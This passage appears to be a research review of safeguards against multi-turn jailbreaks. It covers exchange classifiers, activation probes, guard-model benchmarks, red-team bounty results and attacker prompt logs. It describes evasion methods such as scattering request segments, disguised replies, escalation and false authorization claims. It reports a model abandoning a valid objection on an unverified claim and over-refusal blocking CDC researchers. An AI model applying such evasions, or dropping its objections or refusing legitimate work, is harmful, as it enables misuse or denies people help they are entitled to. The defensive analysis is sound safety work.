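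In one kind of attack, attackers split a harmful request into segments and scattered them through a longer, harmless prompt. The input classifier received every segment but didn't detect the request. In the other, they got the chatbot to answer in disguised terms. The output classifier couldn't detect the harm because the key to the disguise was in the prompt, which it had no access to.

These disguises also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Gradual escalation in plain language probably doesn't have this effect, since the chatbot has nothing to decode.

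### Reading the reply beside its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the target model writes it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole reply to be finished and checked. Each batch is checked with the whole preceding conversation as context. The server stores its earlier computation so that the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text each time.

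The exchange classifier was the standard input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which continued reading into the reply with no new training. Any improvement therefore can't come from special training on exchanges, but it could come from model size, because a smaller model had judged the replies in the older design.

To compare the designs, Anthropic offered bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Participants received eight forbidden questions from one high-risk field and looked for a single method to get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers against checklists derived from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's, and a method that produced passing answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

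| System | Classifier compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
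| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier cut the rate of vulnerabilities by more than half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems had been equally robust, chance alone would produce a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger if we pool the three systems that read exchanges. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the older design would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. (Both calculations treat vulnerabilities as independent events.)

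The pooled systems differ from the old one in other ways. They guarded different versions of Claude, and the last two used newer classifiers. For those two, Anthropic gave participants free access and sample questions with grading checklists. The samples should have made attacks easier, but free access may have encouraged participants to send more queries per success, which would lower the rate in the table.

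The rebuilt classifiers also took more effort to break. Four methods got answers to all eight questions past the old design, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No participant found such a method for the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty program found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that no such method exists. Only one vulnerability was found in the final system, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the old design's measured rate.

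### Making the check cheap

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can use a low threshold because its flags only trigger a second check. It used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade needed about 43% of the compute required to run the large classifier on everything (1/3 + 0.10). Newer models and better software reduced compute further, for a total reduction by a factor of 5.4.

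The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, because it has to read everything. The final system replaces it with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads numbers the target model computes anyway while writing its reply:

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the target model's internal activity at token t, taken from all its layers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

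Training such a probe is harder than running it. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training error at each position:

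vₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ e^(zₛ/τ)

In this formula, zₜ is the averaged raw score and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If three positions have scores of −4, 0 and 4, their weights are 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening as harmless, which prevents false alarms. As with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, however, training doesn't encourage early warning.

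The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test of about 7,000 attack exchanges, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with this classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers of different sizes, because the probe's scores overlapped less with the classifiers' scores. The attacks were recorded in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

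Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. The internal detectors that Karne tested missed most of the softened requests that the target model had answered, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic's probe was trained very differently and may do better, but if soft wording gets a request past it, the second classifier in the cascade never checks that request.

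### What the 0.05% refusal rate measures

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the two scores (0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier). Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it ran alongside the live service without affecting what users received. It flagged 0.05% of queries, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had escalated.

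Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% of its original 2025 system, a drop of 87%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the old design in the table, which refused 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system used an eighth of the compute of the two-stage cascade but refused about 40% more queries, although the figures come from different periods.

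The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so false alarms affected at most that share of traffic. The rate is per query, so over twenty turns false alarms could affect up to about 1% of harmless conversations. These classifiers also cover a narrow field, whereas Llama Guard has to recognize more than a dozen kinds of harm, so the rate isn't a fair standard for general guard models.

The 3.5 in the table is relative to the cost of the old classifiers, not the chatbot. The original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, and Anthropic estimates that the new one adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. At roughly 1%, cost is no longer a good reason for a large company to leave out the context. A small developer who rents a chatbot from another company usually can't read the chatbot's internal activity, so they would still have to pay for a separate classifier.

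### Segments in one prompt and turns over time

When someone scatters segments through one prompt, the classifier receives them all at once. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the evidence arrives gradually, and the chatbot's own replies are part of it. The exchange classifier can use earlier turns because they are in its context. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by number of turns, and both weaknesses they set out to fix involve disguised text. Their trial is good evidence that a classifier should judge a reply together with its prompt, but much weaker evidence that the classifier can combine faint signals from ten plainly worded turns.

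*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured how well a linear rule, the kind a probe uses, can separate harmful from harmless conversations based on a model's internal activity. Separation was weak in the early turns and much better in the middle and late ones. It was best when the model had processed the full conversation. Removing the history or putting the whole conversation into one user message generally made it worse.

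This seems to conflict with Sheta and Masoudi's finding that more history weakened their gradient-based detector on Llama. But they joined the user's messages into a single text without the replies, much like the packed version that did badly here. A model may represent harm better when it receives a conversation in its normal form. The late turns may also just be more explicit, as this paper suggests, in which case a probe would be better at confirming a jailbreak than predicting one.

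### New instructions for Llama Guard 3

Better instructions might be enough if a guard model can already follow a conversation. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama Guard 3 8B in *TRACE*, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. After every reply, they gave the model the full conversation and a rewritten instruction. The model still had to judge the last message, but "taking into account the full conversation trajectory", and it had to label an innocent-looking message unsafe if the conversation was steering toward harm. They then replaced any reply it flagged with a refusal.

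They tested this and other defenses against seven automated multi-turn attack methods, using 120 harmful goals. Every defense protected the chatbot Llama 3.1 8B or a retrained version of it. The last two columns give the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the chatbot answered in full.

| Defense | Average attack success | PHTest prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
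| None | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 with new instructions | 55.1% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| X-Guard: chatbot retrained on multi-turn attacks | 44.4% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| STAIR: chatbot trained to reason about safety, single-turn data | 31.4% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| TRACE: chatbot trained to reason about whole conversations | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

Llama Guard reduced successful attacks by about a quarter. The reduction ranged from 1.6 percentage points against one attack method to 55 against another. Miah and colleagues didn't run it with its standard instructions, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new wording. But telling this guard model to consider the whole conversation was far from enough to solve the problem. The setup used the model's written verdict and blocked few harmless prompts, so a lower threshold might have stopped more attacks without blocking too many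 harmless ones.

TRACE is a retrained chatbot, not a separate classifier. Before each reply, it writes a short analysis listing any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as gradual escalation or splitting up a task. It then rates a benign reading and an adversarial reading of the conversation, each from 1 to 10, gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Miah and colleagues trained it to judge unfinished conversations by cutting off the training conversations after each user message.

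X-Guard and STAIR each have one of TRACE's two main features. X-Guard was trained on multi-turn attacks but writes no analysis, while STAIR reasons first but was trained only on single-turn data. Both did worse than TRACE, which suggests that the combination helps, though the three also differ in training method and data. TRACE also resisted most attacks from the two methods absent from its training, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time.

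Both sets of harmless prompts contain only single messages, so they can't show how often TRACE would wrongly refuse in a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject. The analysis also takes time to write, averaging 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knows the eleven signs could design messages to avoid them.

### Training on compressed conversations

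*Defensive M2S* compresses each conversation into a list of the user's messages, without the replies. This is meant to save computation and could also reduce dilution. The study fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, which averaged 10.6 user turns, and compared three list formats with training on full conversations. The table gives recall on 2,037 harmful conversations from SafeDialBench, averaged over three training runs.

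| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Layout like computer code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8%, while its input fell 94.6%, from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173. But recall dropped in the other eight comparisons. If dilution or length were the main fault in these models, removing most of the text should have helped more often. The list may leave out evidence in the chatbot's replies, or its unfamiliar format may have caused other problems.

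Changing the format from bullets to numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's recall by 60 percentage points, although the messages were the same. In the full-conversation baseline, Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while every other combination varied between runs, so the training may not have changed its verdicts at all.

All the conversations in this test were harmful, so it could not measure false positives. The study measured them on a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, where Llama Guard trained on bulleted lists caught 98.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.1% of the harmless conversations. The same approach caught only 24.1% on SafeDialBench, so what the model learned from one collection transferred poorly to another.

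The study also reports a 93-fold saving in training, from 15.7 million tokens to 169,153. Nearly half of the larger figure is the cost of generating chatbot replies, which a developer with complete transcripts wouldn't need to pay. Most of the rest comes from training on every partial conversation. For n turns with U tokens per user message and R per reply, the two training costs are

- full conversations: (U + R) × n(n + 1)/2
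- compressed conversations: U × n

The second is smaller partly because the guard model trains only on finished conversations, while a live service has to judge unfinished ones. The study didn't test against attackers who know about the compression. They could, for instance, leave the harmful content to the chatbot's replies, which the classifier never reads.

### A running estimate of risk

Some detectors keep a summary of earlier turns and update it as the conversation continues. *SafeDream* keeps a running sum based on a risk score for each turn. To score a turn, it feeds the conversation into the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, and reduces the model's internal activity to 69 numbers, five of which measure activity in directions that earlier research had linked to refusal. A small network converts the 69 numbers into a score, and another predicts how those numbers will change.

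When the sum approaches the alarm level, the system simulates 16 three-turn continuations, eight with messages taken from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. It compares the two sets, in effect estimating how vulnerable the chatbot has become, and raises the alarm early if the attack messages push the sum much higher than the harmless ones do.

On three test sets, the AUC was between 0.908 and 0.915, recall between 88.7% and 91.8%, and the false-positive rate between 6.6% and 8.0%. Alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot's first harmful reply. Five guard models that checked each turn separately raised alarms on average 0.07 to 0.89 turns after it. This comparison is a little unfair to output classifiers, which can't flag a harmful reply before it exists. If the service holds back each reply until the classifier has checked it, an alarm on the same turn is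 early enough. But the late average alarms suggest that the guard models often missed the first harmful reply.

Surprisingly, removing the running sum raised recall on the main test set from 88.7% to 93.8%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. At these settings, the sum mainly prevented false alarms. The simulated continuations contributed more to recall, which fell to 75.4% without them.

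The harmless conversations probably make the false-positive rates look too low. GPT-4o wrote them to match the topic and length of each attack, which is a sensible control. But the researchers also replaced any conversation that one of three safety classifiers flagged, which removed the ones most likely to cause false alarms. Sheta and Masoudi's threshold failed on real chats, so I expect more false alarms with real users. Even if the 7% rate is accurate, blocking that many harmless conversations would be unacceptable, so an alarm would have to trigger a further check instead.

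SafeDream adds little delay, under 5 milliseconds per turn and under 100 more when it simulates continuations. It needs access to the target model's internal activity and must be retrained for each target model, and the researchers tested it on only one.

Keeping information from earlier turns also raises a privacy concern, but a modest one within a single conversation, because the service already has the transcript the chatbot needs to reply. SafeDream adds 133 numbers per turn (69 for the state and 64 for the user's message) and a running total, which might still reveal something about the text. Sending each full conversation to an outside company's guard model would expose much more, as would linking a person's conversations over weeks to catch a jailbreak split across them.

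### Combining the latest turn with the history

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use prompted language models and no further training. One component scores the latest message from 1 to 5, another judges whether the conversation shows malicious intent, and a third judges whether the previous reply may have helped. A formula combines them:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

R is the score of the latest message. Ω combines the verdicts on the history and the previous reply, and is zero if both are clean. The system answers normally if F is at most 2.0, answers under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. If F has risen or held steady over three turns, the system adds a penalty.

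History therefore affects the outcome most when the latest message looks harmless. Suppose Ω is 2. A message that scores 1 gets a total of 3, so the system answers cautiously instead of normally. A message that scores 3 gets a total of 4, so the system refuses. The system refuses a message that scores 5 whatever the history.

Attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defense and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD, across two target models and two automated attack methods. Ma and colleagues then removed one component of THRD at a time and tested each reduced version against one of the attack methods on Llama 3 8B.

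| Version | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| No defense | 86.7% |
| Latest-message score, without history or reply checks | 33.3% |
| Without the history check | 26.1% |
| Without the latest-message score | 25.4% |
| Without the reply check | 17.1% |
| Complete system | 1.6% |

The THRD trial is one of the cleaner tests of whether missing context causes missed jailbreaks. Judging the latest message alone prevented more than half of the attacks, and adding the history and reply checks prevented nearly all the rest. The attacks weren't very drawn out, though. THRD first refused at the second turn in more than half of them, and nearly always by the third. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks that spread their purpose over much longer conversations will be harder to prevent.

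The order of the turns mattered less than the content. Shuffling the history raised attack success from 0.7% to 1.3% on one target model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. In a similar test, however, SafeDream's AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. SafeDream's network had trained only on turns in their proper order, so the unfamiliar order alone may explain the drop. A language model that reads the shuffled text can still recognize much of the user's intent.

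THRD is too slow for most chat services. On a single consumer graphics card, it added about 15 seconds per turn for one target model and 22 for the other, mostly to analyze the history. After one refusal, it also refuses everything else in the conversation, so a single false alarm ends the conversation. On XSTest's harmless prompts, THRD raised the refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points for both target models. If users asked ten such questions per conversation and the errors were independent, THRD would wrongly end about a quarter of the conversations. Removing the permanent refusal raised attack success only from 1.6% to 5.2%, so a general service would probably do better without it.

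*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes THRD and similar systems for reducing a conversation to one score, and cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of each turn isn't enough. The point about averages is correct, but THRD adds the history to the latest score instead of averaging the two. *Cognitive Firewall* proposes four separate checks, on intent, context, consistency and the finished reply, any of which can block. This keeps weak signals from hiding a strong one, but it also gives every harmless message four chances to cause a false alarm.

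### Linked requests and the turn that completes the harm

A harmful purpose may depend on how requests relate to each other, which a running score doesn't record. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes G-Guard, which represents the conversation as a graph. G-Guard extracts entities from the user's queries and connects them, so two requests several turns apart can be close together in the graph. A graph neural network then classifies the result. This could help detect a harmful request split into parts, if the parts share recognizable entities. Because G-Guard checks the input, it doesn't address harm that appears only in the chatbot's replies. Its developers leave new attack strategies and real-time use for future work.

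*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, which reads the conversation history together with the reply that the chatbot is about to send. It looks for the first turn at which the reply, combined with everything before it, would give the user enough to carry out something harmful. TurnGate does not need any single reply to break a rule, so it could catch conversations that an output classifier misses because of its design.

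To train it, Shen and colleagues built the MTID collection, which marks that turn in each attack and includes harmless conversations that closely resemble the attacks. The labels discourage intervening even one turn late, when the user has already assembled what they need, and intervening too early, which means refusing people who are only exploring a subject. That turn is hard to identify because a beginner may need every step explained, while an expert may need only one missing detail. The same conversation can therefore become dangerous at different turns for different users.

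## Tests of deployed chatbots and records of real misuse

A deployed chat service may combine a trained chatbot, several classifiers and staff who review accounts. An outside tester usually learns only whether the service gave the forbidden help. Such tests are closer to real use than tests of a single classifier, but it is harder to tell from them why an attack worked.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

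In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. All are closed, meaning the companies don't publish the models' parameters and outsiders can use them only through a service. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090 across all models. The multi-turn part had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. The published success rates are shares of attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

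Each attack has a yes-or-no label for whether the attacker achieved the objective. Conley and Chang took these labels from Cisco's existing evaluation records and didn't recheck them. They don't report how many labels came from people and how many from software, and they warn against reading the results as absolute rates of harm.

The table gives results for nine models. The single-turn rates for the three Nova models are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the published differences. The last column, calculated from the two rates, gives the number of independent single-turn tries that would produce the multi-turn rate.

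| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Equivalent number of tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | – |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
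| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | – |

The other six models had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%: Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0%), GPT-5.4 Nano (12.6%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (12.2%). All five Claude models had single-turn rates below 4%.

Single-turn results predicted multi-turn results poorly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe in single-turn tests, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude in multi-turn tests. Spreading a request over many turns may not have caused the increases in failures. Two to ten independent tries would be enough to produce them, and Conley and Chang didn't compare multi-turn attacks with the same number of single-turn retries.

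The Nova results are a further reason for caution. All three models did better in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 percentage points. This is probably because the two tests contain different attacks, not because spreading out a request makes it that much easier to refuse. Cisco's team deliberately included single-turn prompts with high success rates, and the Nova models may be especially weak against some of them. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns.

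Small differences between models also mean little. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if attacks were independent, but attacks within the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. If each model faced an equal share of the attacks, about 466, their method gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about 3.9 percentage points either way. If attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 97 independent results per model, and the margin would grow to 8.6 points. That is too wide to rank most of the eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates, though the much higher rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok can't be due to chance.

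Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it. The evaluation was otherwise identical, so the target model probably accounts for much of that change. The type of attack mattered less than the model. Average success rates for the five main types ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, while the weakest and strongest models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each type.

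Conley and Chang describe their results as measurements of base models, not of products with content filters. However, a company can run classifiers on its API, and an outside tester may be unable to switch them off. A successful attack shows that the target model answered and nothing blocked the answer, but not whether a classifier checked the conversation and missed the harm, had no policy on that subject, or wasn't running. A failed attack is just as ambiguous, because either the model or a classifier may have stopped it.

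### Separating the service's blocks from the model's refusals

A response sometimes shows whether the service or the model refused, because a block by the service may come with an error or a code. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index on December 1, distinguishes these two kinds of refusal. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusing. Cisco was one of the partners that supported the launch.

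Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since a malicious user can also run an open model without a classifier. But an open model's score measures only the model, whereas a closed model's score can include the effect of the classifiers around it, so a difference between the two scores may not come from training.

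The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas where context matters a lot. This makes the correct answers easier to agree on, but it also makes the index less informative about multi-turn jailbreaks, where context often determines whether a request is harmful.

*RefusalBench* shows how much the service can affect a result. In May 2026, it tested 19 models on identical prompts about biological research, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for similarities between results from the same model. Of Anthropic's strict refusals, 99.8% carried the same policy code, so *RefusalBench* attributes the difference to how users reach the model, not to the model's parameters.

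These rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the prompts come from a sensitive field and include borderline and dual-use ones. Anthropic's final system in the previous section refused only 0.05% of production queries. But the classifier may regularly obstruct people who work in such a field. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a disease outbreak.

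If a classifier blocks a request before the target model answers, nobody learns whether the model would have refused anyway. Even with a perfect record of which layer acted first, researchers can't tell whether the block prevented harm or was redundant.

### How much a classifier adds to the model's own refusals

Karne answered this question for single requests by testing the target model and the classifiers separately. For every version of the 647 requests, Karne sampled eight replies from Gemma-4-31B-IT. Language models labeled each reply as complying, refusing or avoiding the question, and two people confirmed the labels were accurate. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied.

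Karne then calculated recall separately for the requests that Gemma answered and those it refused. Four of the seven detectors were guard models that read only the request. The other three used Gemma's internal activity. They were a linear probe that read the last token of the request, a probe that learned which tokens to give most weight, and Latent Guard, which compared the request with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. As before, each detector's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary prompts from WildChat.

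| Detector | Recall, indirect, refused | Recall, indirect, answered | Recall, direct, refused | Recall, direct, answered | Direct requests past both layers, if independent | Direct requests past both layers, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% | 8 | 22 |
| WildGuard 7B | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% | 9 | 19 |
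| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% | 18 | 43 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 84% | 35% | 15 | 46 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 97% | 68% | 4 | 23 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 78% | 28% | 20 | 51 |

Every detector did worse on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused, and the answered requests are where a classifier matters most. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard was small on indirect requests but one of the largest on direct requests. Karne found the same overall pattern with Qwen3-32B as the target model.

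The usual measures hide this problem. The four guard models ranked most harmful direct requests above ordinary ones, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. But Gemma already refused 576 of the 647 direct requests, so most of the detections behind these scores were redundant.

The last two columns, calculated from Karne's rounded rates, show why overlap weakens the case for layered defense. The share of harmful requests that gets past both layers is

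share the model answers × share of those answered requests that the classifier misses

Gemma answered 71 of the 647 direct requests, or 11%. Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all direct requests. If their errors were independent, about 2.5% of the requests (0.11 × 0.23), or 16 of the 647, would get past both. But Llama Guard missed 65% of the 71 requests that Gemma answered, so about 46 did. Across the seven detectors, two to five times as many requests got through as would be expected if the errors were independent.

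WildGuard still helped as a second layer, letting through about 19 of the 71 answered requests, all of which would have got through without a detector. But multiplying the two layers' overall failure rates does not reliably give the failure rate of the combination.

Karne's measurements inside Gemma help explain the overlap. Karne measured how far each request lay along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on their wording, while requests that it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, between the two groups, so it tended to miss the requests that Gemma answered.

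### Adding more detectors

An operator could try to fill the gaps by running several detectors. Karne tested this on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. The best single detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, counting a request as caught if either detector flagged it.

Most of that improvement came from accepting more false alarms. The pair of detectors flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. With its threshold loosened to flag 1.8% on its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 116, so adding the second detector prevented only eight more misses at the same false-alarm rate.

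Karne limited every combination of detectors to false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts. Under that limit, flagging a prompt when either of two detectors flagged it never beat the best single detector. Averaging two detectors' scores beat it for only one of the 21 possible pairs, which had 133 misses. Combining all seven detectors did worse, with 184 misses. Each detector adds its own false alarms, so keeping the total at 1% requires a stricter threshold for every detector.

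Fifteen of the 21 pairs of detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent, even though no attacker had searched for wording that fooled both. The overlap arose from rewording requests less explicitly, which people may also do without knowing about classifiers.

These results don't rule out every layered design. Karne's guard models read only the request, so all the layers judged the same soft wording. An output classifier reads the reply, where the harmful content may be explicit, so its errors could overlap less with the model's. Layers seem most useful when they use different evidence, as Anthropic's probe and exchange classifier did. Adding another model that reads the same text may help little.

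Karne's requests were also single messages. In a multi-turn jailbreak, each message can be mild enough to avoid both a refusal and a flag, so the same overlap seems likely. Measuring it would require recording the chatbot's decision and the classifier's score at every turn.

### A government test of consumer chatbots

Cisco's study used the services that companies offer to developers, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested consumer products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes covert tests in which investigators asked widely used chatbots for harmful help.

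The investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the tests. The investigators kept going, and in under 12 hours on each platform they obtained information that GAO judged viable for causing serious harm.

Each service refused when the investigators asked openly, so a complete lack of safeguards can't explain the later failures. The services may have treated the refused request and a later, less open one as unrelated, or the investigators may simply have persisted until an attempt worked. The results also don't show whether a model or a classifier failed. Four successful tests show that determined people could get past these products, but they are too few to estimate how often an attempt would succeed.

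### Prompt logs from real attackers

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, analyzes prompt logs and related files from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Most of the time, the researchers found, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Among the most common claims was that the user owned the equipment. Other users described their work as a security exercise or as part of a program that pays for reports of flaws.

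Such claims are difficult for any classifier to judge because honest security researchers make them too. One user in the logs appears to be a legitimate researcher working within an authorized program. Unless a dishonest user reveals their purpose elsewhere in the conversation, the service needs outside evidence, such as proof of authorization, to tell them apart. Talos observed that models sometimes requested such proof, but in some cases repeating the claim was enough.

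Several users revealed their purpose gradually. One user's first request sounded like a test of their own systems, and the model built the basic tool. When later messages made the real purpose clear, the model objected repeatedly, but the user already had the tool. A classifier that flags only clear evidence of misuse would also have flagged this conversation too late.

In another case, the model objected to a bulk-mailing project because the messages would mislead recipients. It dropped the objection after one unverified claim about where the addresses had come from, and supplied its own explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim. Longer memory alone wouldn't have helped, because the model had correctly used the evidence it needed from earlier turns before abandoning it.

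Talos also found people who divided their work between sessions. One group had built a system with more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow task and neutral instructions, and the researchers saw little or no sign of resistance from the models. The researchers attribute this to safeguards that judge each request separately. That explanation fits the logs, but files from a user's computer don't contain a provider's classifier scores, so the provider may have checked only single requests, or it may have checked more and still missed the connection between them.

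Some safeguards worked, but their effect was limited. When a model refused to continue, one user switched to a model without such restrictions, which completed the task. A better classifier on the first service would at most have delayed that user.

The logs are strong evidence that simple methods can succeed in real use, but poor evidence of how often they do. Talos doesn't report a success rate, and its collection includes only people careless enough to leave their files exposed. Careful attackers may use more sophisticated methods, and leaving them out would make attackers seem less skilled than they are. People who gave up after an early refusal or lost their account probably left less material to find, which would make safeguards seem weaker than they are.

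The sample also consists mainly of people using AI to write software or operate computers. Someone asking a general chatbot for harmful information might behave differently. The researchers also couldn't always tell authorized security work from crime, so some apparent failures may have been appropriate help.

### Acting on accounts over time

A service can respond to suspicious behavior without catching every message. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections, and treats misuse "at scale" as a separate problem once a model is public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses.

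According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company escalates cases with signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, using structured criteria, additional context and expert help. It can disable an account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It keeps its criteria for doing so flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of planned violence in a conversation.

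Combining evidence from several conversations can make a weak classifier more useful. Suppose it flags 20% of an attacker's conversations and 1% of an ordinary user's, with errors that are independent across conversations. If the operator investigates every account with at least two flags in ten conversations, it investigates 62% of attackers and 0.4% of ordinary users. If it judged each account on a single conversation, it would investigate 20% of attackers and 1% of ordinary users.

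Most investigations would still concern innocent people. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the operator would investigate about 68 ordinary users for each attacker it found. The real number could be higher, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same accounts. So an automatic ban after two flags would be a bad policy, and a slower review with more context makes sense.

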